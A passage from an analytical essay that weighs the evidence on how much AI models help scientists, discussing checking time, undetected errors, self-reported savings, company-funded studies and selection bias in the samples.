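The last two rows are the most relevant to benchmarks. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 2% helps this biologist about as much as cutting checking time from 105 minutes to 30, which might happen if the model linked each claim to the right passage in a paper. An accuracy score might show the lower error rate but not the shorter checking time. The same model can also save time for scientists who can easily fix its mistakes but waste the time of those whose experiments are ruined by them.

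The example leaves out the biologist's own errors. If the biologist would let through 0.05 serious errors a week working alone, only the other 0.05 are attributable to the model, and the net saving in the first row rises to 4.25 hours. The scientists in the survey may also have already subtracted checking time from their seven hours, in which case subtracting it again would understate the benefit.

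The harm from undetected errors is the hardest part to measure, because people cannot report mistakes they have not noticed. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed scientists about one recent programming task and how they decided the AI's output was acceptable. Questions about a specific occasion probably produce better answers than questions about an average week, but they can't reveal an error that passed the scientist's checks.

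### Reported savings and finished work

EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not compare its participants with a separate group working without the tools. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, quoted by 许, argues that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) looked at research output, although it too relied on self-reports. Among 1,260 quantitative social scientists, the 20% who regularly used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They had also started about 10% more empirical projects, but there was no evidence that they had submitted more new papers to journals.

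Journal submissions may lag behind because the agents were new. Coding agents may also help people start projects more than finish them, and the laboratory trial with novices showed hints of the same pattern. Or productive researchers may adopt new tools early, in which case some of the extra working papers would have appeared anyway. Anthropic is running an experiment that randomises access to Claude Code, which should help separate this last explanation from the others.

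Heavy use is ambiguous for similar reasons. A follow-up message may mean that the first answer was poor, or that it was good enough to build on. Liao and colleagues found that, within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when a request needed more expertise. This finding fits both readings, because harder requests produce more mistakes and give a scientist more to discuss.

### Who took part and who paid

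All three companies sell the models they studied. Liao works at the University of California, Berkeley, and is a paid contractor at OpenAI, where the other two members of the team work. The companies' involvement is hard to avoid because outside researchers would struggle to obtain such records, but the companies also decide which questions to ask and which results to publish. Findings that do little to help sales, such as the complaints about checking, deserve somewhat more trust than the estimates of time saved.

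The people in the samples probably like AI more than the average scientist does. Those in OpenAI's sample had joined a programme that offered free access. Codreanu and colleagues recruited participants through online panels, which Hall points out may over-represent frequent users. Anthropic's sessions come only from people who had already chosen to use Claude for research.

OpenAI could have used a lottery to deal with part of this problem. Its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) says the company received more than 13,000 applications in the first wave and would fill the first 10,000 places by lottery. Comparing the later work of winners and losers would show the effect of offering access. Many losers would have used other models, so the comparison would measure the value of this offer, not of AI as a whole. *Science at the Frontier* covers only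 people who got in, and the company has since replaced the lottery with a first-come, first-served system.

### What daily use does show

Nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues use AI every day. Even if recruiting from online panels made this figure twice the true share, almost a quarter of scientists would be daily users. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) cites a less selective, nationally representative survey in which 65% of academic scientists used AI tools in their research at least some of the time.

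Regular use is evidence against the view that models are of little use to scientists. People may try a tool out of curiosity, but they have less reason to use it every day if it keeps wasting their time. The evidence is strongest for work that the user can judge at once, such as an edited paragraph or a script that runs or crashes. It is weaker for summaries of unfamiliar papers, because a scientist who never discovers the mistakes has no reason to stop using the model.
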